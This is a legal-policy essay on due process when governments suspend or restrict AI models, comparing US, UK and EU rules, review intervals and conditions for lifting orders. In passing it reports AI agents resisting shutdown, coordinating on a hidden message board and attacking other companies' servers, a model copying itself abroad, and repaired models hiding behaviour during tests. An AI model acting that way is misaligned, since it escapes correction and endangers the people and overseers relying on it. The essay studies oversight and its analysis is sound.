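American courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits until a state agency concluded from medical reports that his disability had ended. The agency sent him its reasons and invited him to reply in writing. He did, but it stopped the payments without a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this, noting that Eldridge had been able to respond in writing, could have a full hearing later and would receive back pay if he won.

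The Court weighed three things:

1. how much the decision affects the person
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
3. the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

An AI company would have a stronger argument than Eldridge on the first point in one respect, because it would not be compensated for its losses if it later won. Customers who move to a competitor during a mistaken shutdown won't come back because of a later ruling. The second point also favours the company, which often knows more about the test results than the official does. But on the third point, the government's interest in preventing an irreversible loss of control is far stronger than its interest in saving money on benefits.

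In a hypothetical case, a one-day hearing lowers the chance of a mistaken order from 20% to 10%, and a mistaken order would cost $2 billion. The hearing is therefore worth $200 million on average. If the disaster the official fears would cost $100 billion, waiting a day makes sense unless the disaster has more than a 0.2% chance of happening *during that day*.

If a model has a 2% chance of causing the disaster over a year, spread evenly, the chance is about 0.005% each day. It would take about five weeks to reach 0.2%, the point at which the expected harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of a hearing. An official could therefore hold a two-week hearing even if the model were too dangerous to leave on the market for a year. Agents that are already spreading through another company's servers could exceed 0.2% almost at once. So the decision to skip a hearing should depend mainly on how likely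 the disaster is before the hearing could finish.

Courts have long allowed the government to act before holding a hearing in some emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy spoiled food before its owner had a hearing. A closer precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Interior Secretary had to respond within five days. An order to stop mining lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing. An AI statute could probably authorize similar orders without violating the Constitution, as long as the company got a prompt and genuine chance to respond afterwards.

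### What a company may see in a national security case

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, near a US Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign acquisitions, told Ralls to stop construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had been able to present its case to officials, but they never showed the company the evidence against it.

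In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court applied the *Mathews* test and ruled for the company. The government had to tell Ralls about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not require the government to disclose classified information, and it did not decide whether President Obama had been right about the risk.

The White House claimed that officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A company might get a good idea of what the government wants from such talks, but Ralls had talked to officials too. The talks would probably not have satisfied the court in *Ralls* if officials did not show Anthropic the unclassified evidence.

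Still, the case gives AI companies only limited protection. Ralls lost its property after a review that took months, and a court might excuse an official who had only hours to act. An agency could also classify its test results, and the ruling does not cover classified evidence.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House version of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, would give a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an emergency order, but the company would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for a review, as long as it did so within 60 days of receiving the order.

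The bill would not have authorised the Fable 5 order, because a method of getting around a model's safeguards is not a covered incident. But the order's timing can illustrate the bill's deadlines. A company that received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June would have to petition by 5:21 p.m. on Sunday. The Secretary would have to answer by Friday 19 June at the latest, and the company could go to court until 11 August.

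The company's lawyers might have to guess why the Secretary issued the order, because no clause requires the Secretary to give the company any reasons or evidence. The Secretary must, however, send Congress a report that includes the determination behind the order. The simplest fix would be to require the Secretary to send the company the same determination with the order.

The clause that treats silence as refusal can help the company. The D.C. appeals court normally refuses to hear a challenge while the same company's request for reconsideration is pending, so without the clause an official could delay the case by not answering. But a silent refusal gives the judges no reasoning to review. The bill also sets no deadline for the court. A company could ask the judges to suspend the order while they considered the case, but it would have to persuade them that it was likely to win and that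 the order was doing it irreparable harm.

The bill gives companies more protection against fines. The Secretary must give a company reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it for defying an order. It makes sense to require a hearing before a fine and not before an emergency shutdown, since delaying a fine puts nobody in danger. But if an order lasts for months, the company should get a hearing on it too.

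The FRONTIER Act, another bill, deals with this more directly by separating provisional orders from final ones. That separation would do little good if officials could instead use a law with fewer safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

### The British proposals

ControlAI's draft UK superintelligence bill, which is not law, contains two powers to stop work on AI. The Home Secretary could issue a *suspension notice* to someone who has broken the law or is likely to, if their activity risks contributing to a superintelligent system. The power to issue an *emergency direction* depends instead on the level of a system's precursor skills.

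Oddly, the emergency power has more safeguards than the power to issue a suspension notice. A suspension notice has to state its grounds and identify the activity or equipment it covers. An emergency direction must also set out the evidence or assessment behind it. Before giving one, the Home Secretary would have to consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the direction would affect the developer's lawful activities and whether a milder measure would be enough. A direction can last up to six months before renewal, but the draft sets no maximum for a suspension notice. A minister could therefore avoid most of the safeguards by issuing a suspension notice whenever both powers applied.

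The draft provides no hearing before or after either power is used, and no right of appeal. Disobeying without a reasonable excuse could lead to two years in prison.

A company would still have some protection from English common law. It could seek *judicial review*, in which the High Court decides whether a minister acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, but not whether the decision was the one the judges would have made. Courts can also require a hearing when the statute doesn't mention one. In 2009 the Treasury used a counter-terrorism law to cut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, off from London's financial markets. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the Treasury should have warned the bank and let it respond first, although the statute didn't say so. The judges accepted that there could be exceptions where a warning was impractical or would defeat the purpose of the order. A developer could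 use the ruling to challenge a suspension notice issued without warning when there had been time to give one.

Parliament would do better to write the notice rule into the statute. If it leaves the matter to common law, neither companies nor officials will know in advance how much notice is required.

ControlAI also helped Alex Sobel propose a kill switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from more than ten MPs from several parties. It would let a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. Ministers have already rejected a similar power in the House of Lords. A company could challenge such an order in the High Court, but the order would go to the data centre's operator, who may know very little about the AI system running there. The shutdown could also cut off other customers' computers. A fair procedure would have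 to include notice to the developer as well as the operator, and probably also to any hospital or bank that used the same data centre.

### The EU's rules for models and for systems

EU law has one set of rules for general-purpose *models*, such as GPT-6 Astra, and another for AI *systems*, which are products, such as chatbots, built on models.

For models, the procedure begins with classification. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will. The developer can argue in the same notification that the model is an exception. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate other models on its own initiative.

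Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, and Article 92 lets it test the model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before each of these steps, but doesn't have to. If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue before an Article 93 request, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This resembles the deal between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, except that the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision.

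Article 94 provides the right to be heard by applying the protections that EU law already gives companies whose products face a ban. An authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

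The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets more detailed rules for models, mostly on tests and fines. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The developer receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can usually see the Commission's evidence without redactions, but they must not share it with the developer. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents to anyone. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

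The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that on first examination the developer seems to have broken the AI Act. The developer cannot see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, which come later. A developer under an interim ban would know the grounds but might have to respond without most of the evidence. It could ask the EU courts to annul the ban, which would normally stay in force while they considered the case.

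The rules for systems are newer. The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 to put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. These powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If another company builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority usually supervises that chatbot.

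Before finding that a system breaks the law, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain in them what measures it is considering. The company then has a right to see the file on terms it negotiates with the office, which sets the terms if they can't agree. The ten-working-day rule for models also applies here. The AI Office must also publish its final decisions, which would give other companies guidance that the private settlement over Fable 5 did not provide.

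Industry and advocacy groups wanted different changes to the drafts. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence in the draft rules on models and more protection for the models' security in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) welcomed the same draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* because it helped the EU to examine models and hold their developers accountable. The procedural rules for systems were still a draft in November, when the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supported the draft's safeguards on access to the file. The institute also asked for better protection for outsiders who give information to the Commission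 and for equal treatment on time limits.

| Text | Status | Before the order | After the order | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as the US used them in June | Law, though lawyers dispute whether it covers this use | No formal hearing | Private negotiation | Very limited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Nothing | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days | Federal appeals court |
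| UK superintelligence bill | Bill | Nothing in the draft | Nothing in the draft | Judicial review under common law |
| EU rules for models | Law | Ten working days, or 21 days before a fine; none if urgent | Prompt hearing and review if the order came first | EU courts |
| EU rules for systems | Law, with detailed procedure still in draft | Preliminary findings and at least ten working days; none if urgent | Prompt hearing and review if the order came first | EU courts |

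### When showing a test would spoil it

A developer that sees a test can train its model to pass it. Both European texts therefore let testers hide what they are doing. The Commission can require a developer to switch off the logs that would record the tests. Under the UK draft, an inspector could forbid the developer from watching or recording a test, and the government could release only general conclusions that did not reveal the testing methods.

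The secrecy clause in the UK draft undermines the rule that an emergency direction must state the evidence or assessment behind it. If the evidence came from an inspector's test, the company might learn only that its model's hacking score was too high. It would be unable to point out a configuration error or object to how the testers had scored cheating, a choice that greatly changed METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

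An authority could disclose the tasks it relied on and keep others in reserve, as exam boards do when they publish past papers. This works for short tasks but would be expensive for a simulation as elaborate as Zero Energy. For large tests, the EU's use of outside experts is a better model. The experts could check the whole test for mistakes, while the company received the results, the scoring method and a few examples. The scoring method should never be secret, because knowing how testers count a refusal doesn't help a model hack a network.

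An authority that switches off a developer's logs has to keep a complete record itself. Otherwise, nobody could later check whether the model behaved as the testers claimed.

### Evidence that a company cannot see

Secret intelligence creates a harder problem because even the company's chosen experts may not be allowed to see it. British courts sometimes use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent. In 2009 the House of Lords considered control orders, which could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day. It ruled that the suspects also had to know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions.

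An AI company needs something similar, though a judge might give a business less protection than a person who could lose their liberty. An advocate who reads in a log that a model copied itself to a foreign server cannot tell whether the log is genuine without asking the engineers who designed the logging. The authority should at least tell the company what the model did, under what conditions and how often. It could usually do that without revealing how it found out.

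In June, the concern reportedly came from another company's research, so there was less reason for secrecy than if it had come from a spy. The Future of Life Institute is right to want protection for informants, because a business that reports a flaw may reasonably fear retaliation, especially from a company it depends on. But Anthropic needed to know the technique to fix the flaw, and officials could have described the technique without naming the informant.

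### Delay and disruption

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted about two days, so an order that had to wait ten working days for the company's reply would have come too late. This is a good argument for letting an authority act before the company responds, but only for orders that stop something urgent. If an agent is attacking other people's computers, cutting off its internet access and revoking its passwords might deal with the immediate danger. The company could then have a hearing before the authority decided on a full shutdown.

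Very short deadlines can also make an order do more damage than officials intended. The Fable 5 order targeted foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups within 90 minutes. With a day to comply, the company might have blocked the riskiest uses immediately and worked out how to restrict the rest. If officials thought waiting even one day was too dangerous, they should have ordered a complete shutdown and explained why.

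A sudden shutdown harms customers who have done nothing wrong. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to notify users as far as practicable, but a hospital that learns of a shutdown as it happens has little time to respond. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, which are more useful because they include moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the system. That fallback would have to be ready before an emergency, because it would take too long to build during one.

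Some officials may worry that companies will deliberately make customers so dependent on a system that no one dares to stop it. Regulators can address this by requiring operators of critical services to test their fallbacks regularly, and by letting them request short exemptions that apply only to them. The Commerce Department did something similar when it restored Mythos 5 for critical infrastructure first, though that took two weeks.

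None of the texts gives customers their own right to challenge an order. Only the company can petition under the AI Kill Switch Act, and it may prefer to stay on good terms with its regulator. Anthropic negotiated while Legion went to court. A law could let seriously affected customers submit evidence, or at least require the authority to consider the effect on them in its written decision.

### An illustrative timetable

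The following timetable combines parts of these laws and proposals, but no legislature has adopted it. It has an ordinary track for risks that can wait about five weeks and an emergency track for cases where serious harm is too likely within that time.

| Step | Ordinary track | Emergency track |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 0: written findings, with the grounds and the measure under consideration | Hour 0: an order that takes effect at once or by a realistic deadline, with brief written grounds |
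| Evidence | Day 0: unclassified evidence to the company, confidential evidence to its outside lawyers and experts | Within 24 hours: the same, beginning with the test results or logs behind the order |
| Answer | By day 21, with an extension for tests that take longer to repeat | As soon as the company is ready |
| Decision | By day 35, with written reasons and a reply to the company's main points | Within five days of the answer, with written reasons |
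| Review | Court challenge within 60 days of the decision | Court challenge at any time from hour 0; automatic referral to a judge if the authority misses its deadline |
| Next step | The measure takes effect | A full hearing within 30 days if the order is still in force |

The 21-day period comes from the EU's rules on fines, and the 30-day hearing comes from American mining law. The five-day decision appears in both the mining law and the AI Kill Switch Act. The 24-hour and 35-day limits are guesses that a legislature would need to check with the people who run the tests.

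The emergency track differs from the AI Kill Switch Act in two ways. The company does not have to petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, because it should not lose that right if it needs three days to repeat a test. And if the authority does not respond by its deadline, a judge takes over the case while the order remains in force. Lifting the order automatically because an official missed a deadline would be dangerous, but leaving the company with an unexplained refusal would reward the authority for delaying.

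Under this timetable, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable 5 that Friday evening if it had the legal power. By Saturday evening, Anthropic would have received a description of the bypass and could have started trying to fix it or show that other models had the same weakness. If Anthropic had answered on Monday, it would have received a written decision by the following Saturday, six days before the department allowed anyone to use Mythos 5 again.

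## Reassessing a determination and lifting restrictions

Officials restrict an AI system based on evidence from tests, but the system may change enough within a few months to make that evidence outdated. A law therefore has to specify when officials must reassess the system and what would justify lifting the restriction.

### Why a finding goes out of date

The developer may change the system. Retraining can remove a dangerous tendency or add one, and new tools can make an existing one more dangerous. If the operator of the warehouse agent put it in charge of forklifts, its tendency to restart itself after a shutdown could injure people, even if the model had not changed. The developer may also repair the safeguards, or an outsider may find a way around them, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did with Fable 5.

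Better tests can overturn a finding about a system even when the system has not changed. For example, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the log.

Competitors can also release similar models. Restricting one model then prevents less damage, so the decision rule requires a higher probability of disaster. If that threshold rose from 2% to 17%, an official who had restricted a model because of an estimated 5% probability could no longer justify the restriction, even though the estimate had not changed. But the official should examine the competing models before lifting the restriction. Otherwise, companies could free one another from restrictions by releasing dangerous models quickly.

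The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, creates a different problem because its trigger is a past incident. Even a thorough repair of the system would not change the fact that the incident happened. A useful review would therefore have to assess how likely another incident is, which the original determination does not require.

### What the laws and bills provide

| Measure | Status | How long it lasts | How it can end early |
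|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | Bill | No limit | Petition within 48 hours or court challenge within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Bill | Up to 45 days | The Commerce Secretary must lift it if the risk has passed or the order's conditions are met |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Bill | 90 days, renewable | The same |
| UK superintelligence bill, emergency direction | Bill | Up to six months, renewable | No procedure in the draft |
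| UK superintelligence bill, suspension notice | Bill | Whatever period the notice sets | The Home Secretary can withdraw it |
| EU AI Act, designation of a model as a systemic risk | Law | No limit | The provider can request reassessment after six months |
| US export controls, as used in June | Law, though lawyers dispute this use | Until the Commerce Department withdraws them | Private negotiation |

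The table omits California's SB 53, which is law, because it gives no official the power to restrict a model. The law requires large developers to review their own safety frameworks at least once a year.

The EU rule concerns a classification that brings extra duties but does not take a model off the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider's request for reassessment must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but can choose whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

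This right applies only to models that the Commission itself has designated. A provider whose model passes the computing threshold can argue for an exception when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 does not describe a later opportunity to do so.

Under ControlAI's draft of the UK bill, the Home Secretary could renew an emergency direction only after reviewing it, concluding that the conditions for giving it still held, and laying a statement of reasons before Parliament. The Home Secretary could renew it any number of times without Parliament's approval. The statement would at least make it harder to keep a company restricted out of habit. But if the company solved the problem in the second month, the draft would not oblige the Home Secretary to end the direction before the sixth.

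The draft's other six-monthly review covers rules rather than individual systems. Before requiring developers to take precautions, the Home Secretary would have to publish a "precautionary assessment" explaining which threats each precaution addresses, how it would reduce them, and why the precautions are no more restrictive than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review this assessment at least every six months and whenever the regulations changed. The review could show that a test is outdated, but it would not reopen a direction against a particular company.

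The annual update in the AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limitation. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and technology, but not to review existing orders. A company that repaired its system three months after an order would have missed both deadlines for challenging the order. It could still ask the Secretary to lift or ease the order, but the Secretary would not have to answer.

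The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules. The U.S. House text requires every order to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the risk. The company can apply to have all or part of the order lifted, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days. The Secretary must also publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary. Other developers could then learn what had satisfied the government, which they could not do after Anthropic's private settlement in June. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish refusals, even though refusals would show developers what had fallen short. These clauses may change, since Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that Lori Trahan had released an outline of a revised bill but no text.

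### How much can change between reviews

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. If the trend continues, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months. That is about 2.8 times in six months and 8 times in a year. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as this table shows:

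| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

These figures describe the best models available at each date, but a restricted model does not improve while unused. If it could complete eight-hour tasks when officials restricted it, the best models a year later would complete 64-hour tasks. By then, the restricted model might add little to the danger from other systems. The figures also measure ability, not the tendency to resist control, so an eightfold increase in task length does not mean the risk of losing control is eight times greater.

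The calculation is more worrying for legal thresholds and for findings that a developer's safety measures are adequate. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its computing and spending thresholds at least once every two years, a period in which task length would grow 64-fold. The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which makes little sense if developers find ways to build more capable models with less computing.

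Shorter intervals help, but they require more work. A thorough test takes time to design, and AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. A regulator that repeated every evaluation monthly would probably reuse the same tests, which developers could learn to pass.

Reviews triggered by specific events avoid some of this waste. If a dangerous change is equally likely on any day of a six-month cycle, a scheduled review would catch it three months later on average, and task length would have grown about 1.7 times by then. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months. They would also have to report within seven days of concluding that new information, new abilities or material changes to a model had invalidated an earlier finding. The Commerce Department could order further assessments after a serious incident or a substantial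 modification.

But an event leads to a review only if somebody notices it. In early July, OpenAI's leaders could not have told an assessor about the agents' message board, because they did not know it existed. A company might also persuade itself that a change was too small to report. So scheduled reviews are still necessary, especially for problems that nobody is looking for. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also combines the two approaches. Under it, companies should generally update their reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if a model gains important new tools or is involved in a serious incident.

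Successful repairs should lead to a review too. A fixed waiting period like the one in Article 52 would poorly suit an order that keeps a model off the market, because a company that fixed the fault in two months would have to wait another four. But without any limit, a company could file the same application every week. The FRONTIER Act has a better solution, which is to let the Secretary quickly reject a repeated application that contains no substantial new facts.

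### Automatic expiry or a standing order

If an order expires automatically, officials must justify keeping it, whereas under a standing order the company must justify lifting it. The case for automatic expiry is strongest when an official acted on incomplete evidence, because a hurried decision could otherwise become permanent. But a dangerous system could return to use because an official missed a deadline.

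The FRONTIER Act shows how serious that second problem could be. A company has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40. The provisional order expires on day 45, so the Secretary has five days to issue a final one. If the Secretary misses that deadline, it is too late for a final order, which can be issued only while a provisional one is in force, and the bill does not allow another provisional order based on the same facts. Federal officials could not use another law to restrict the model on the same ground either, because the bill would make this procedure the only way to do so.

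These limits serve a good purpose, since without them an official could avoid the expiry date by reissuing the same order. But a dangerous model should not return to use because of a clerical delay. The bill could let a judge briefly extend an order while the Secretary finishes the decision.

To renew an order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need to make a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, based on the facts at that time. The company could argue that a model it had switched off posed no imminent risk. The bill's rule on lifting orders avoids this argument because it is based on what the risk would be if the order ended. Congress should use the same wording for renewals.

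Officials should not need new evidence of danger every 90 days if a model hasn't changed, because the original test results still apply. If the developer claims to have repaired the model, it should let officials test the repair, and officials should have to explain any remaining concern. If the developer refuses access, officials should be able to rely on the old results. The bill gives the Secretary the burden of proof at the hearing on a provisional order, but it does not assign the burden when a company later applies to have an order lifted.

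### The example of terrorist designations

The United States has tried both approaches in its rules on foreign terrorist organisations. Once the Secretary of State designates a group, banks must freeze its money and knowingly giving it material support is a crime. Before 2004, a designation ended after two years unless the Secretary renewed it. Congress then made designations last until they are revoked or set aside. A group can now petition for removal after two years, but it must show that circumstances have changed enough to justify removal. The Secretary has 180 days to respond to a petition, and must review any designation that has gone five years without a review.

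The People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, petitioned the State Department in 2008 to revoke its terrorist designation, and the department refused in January 2009. A federal appeals court sent the case back in 2010 because the department had not let the group answer the unclassified evidence before deciding. The department still had not made a new decision by June 2012, so the court gave it four months to do so and warned that it would otherwise set aside the designation. The Secretary of State revoked the designation that September.

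For AI, the useful parts of this system are its combination of petitions and mandatory reviews and the court's willingness to attach a consequence to a missed deadline. Mandatory reviews matter because a company might not petition if it feared angering the government or had moved on to a newer product.

The intervals are far too long to copy. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than 30,000-fold in five years. A terrorist group's danger also depends largely on its members' intentions, and outsiders may need years of evidence to conclude that they have renounced violence, but a developer can retrain a model in days and invite inspectors to test it. A two-year wait before petitioning is therefore reasonable for a terrorist group, but not for a company that has repaired its product.

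### When a changed system is still the same system

A restriction would be useless if a company could escape it by slightly changing the model and renaming it. When a designated terrorist group adopts a new name, US law lets the Secretary of State add that name to the existing designation. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent rule, so if an order named one model, a court might have to decide whether the order also covered a slightly retrained version.

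Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would normally cover versions of a model that the developer fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The rule would apply to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to continue the restricted activity. It would not apply to someone unconnected to them who independently downloaded and modified the weights.

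This broad rule makes evasion difficult, but it could also restrict a safer replacement. Developers often use existing models to produce training data for new ones, so an order against one model could cover much of a company's next generation of models. The Secretary could exempt a safer replacement in the order or lift the restriction for it, which makes the 14-day deadline for applications important.

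Measuring the size of a change is not a good alternative. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold may be a sensible way to divide responsibility between companies, but a person can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing, and changing a model's tools may need no training.

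When a system changes, regulators should ask whether the change could affect the reason for the original finding. A restriction should carry over to the new version until someone shows that the change has removed the danger. A favourable finding should lapse when a change could make it wrong, such as when an agent that passed its tests without internet access is later given access. A cosmetic change, such as a new colour scheme for a chatbot, would affect neither kind of finding.

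Officials should sometimes treat the same weights as two different systems when they run with different permissions. If the warehouse agent's operator removed its permission to restart itself, and tests confirmed that staff could shut it down, there would be little reason to keep restricting that configuration. The restriction could still apply to any version that kept the permission.

### Evidence for lifting a restriction

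Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, returned to service under detailed conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Boeing redesigned the software to compare two sensors and to limit how far it could move the controls. The FAA published its proposed technical changes for public comment in August 2020 and lifted the grounding order that November. Before a grounded aircraft could carry passengers, its airline had to install the new software, alter some wiring, retrain its pilots and make a test flight with that aircraft.

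These conditions addressed a known cause and covered the wiring and the pilots as well as the software. After the order was lifted, airlines still had to complete the work on each aircraft before it could fly again. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to retrain a model, limit its permissions, train staff in emergency shutdown and check each installation before reconnecting it.

However, meeting the conditions set for one fault does not prove that a product is safe in other ways. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a defect unrelated to the earlier software fault.

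The comparison with aircraft is weakest where the cause of the problem is unknown. Engineers could reproduce the faulty sensor reading in a simulator and see whether the new software handled it. A retrained AI model might behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with aircraft.

Suppose officials think an attempted repair is equally likely to have fixed a model or taught it to hide its behaviour. A fixed model always passes the follow-up test, while one that hides its behaviour passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the repair is genuine is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%, barely above the 50% officials started with. If only 30% of models that hide their behaviour passed a more realistic test, a pass would raise the chance to about 77%.

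Officials should state in advance what a developer must show, but keep some of the tests secret. A condition such as "scores below 1% on this test" gives the developer a reason to train the model for that test. A better condition would require the model to accept shutdown across many realistic tasks, including ones the developer has not seen. Officials can rely more on changes they can check without guessing the model's intentions, such as removing its access to outside networks.

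A grounded aircraft is harmless, but a thief could copy a suspended model's weights, or its developer could keep using it in-house unless the order forbade that. AI could also advance much further than aircraft during a long suspension. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would increase 32-fold in 20 months. A company might therefore abandon a restricted model long before satisfying every condition and ask to release its successor instead.

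### Partial and staged release

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users, uses or methods of access instead of banning a model completely, and make the restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. An order could, for example, allow a model to write code on an isolated computer but not to use the internet. The developer could regain some income while it worked on the remaining problem, and officials could see how the model behaved in ordinary work.

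A staged release could start with monitored use by the developer, then extend to a small group of customers, and finally to the public. If 3,000 monitored tasks produced no failure, officials could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000. Ordinary customers might generate that many tasks in a day, at far lower cost than a specially built test.

But a small trial can miss problems that appear only at scale. About 1,200 agents used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial with ten agents might never have produced anything similar. A system waiting for a better opportunity could also behave well through every early stage. Officials should therefore gradually increase the number of agents and their access, and stop if monitoring fails to keep up.

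The order in which customers regain access should depend on the risk. In June, the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 first to organisations that run critical infrastructure. That order can make sense when the concern is misuse by outsiders and the model helps those organisations find security flaws. If the concern is that the model might resist shutdown, power companies and hospitals should be among the last to get it back, because a failure there would do the most harm and switching the system off could also be dangerous. Publishing the weights should come last, because officials could not undo it if the next review went badly.
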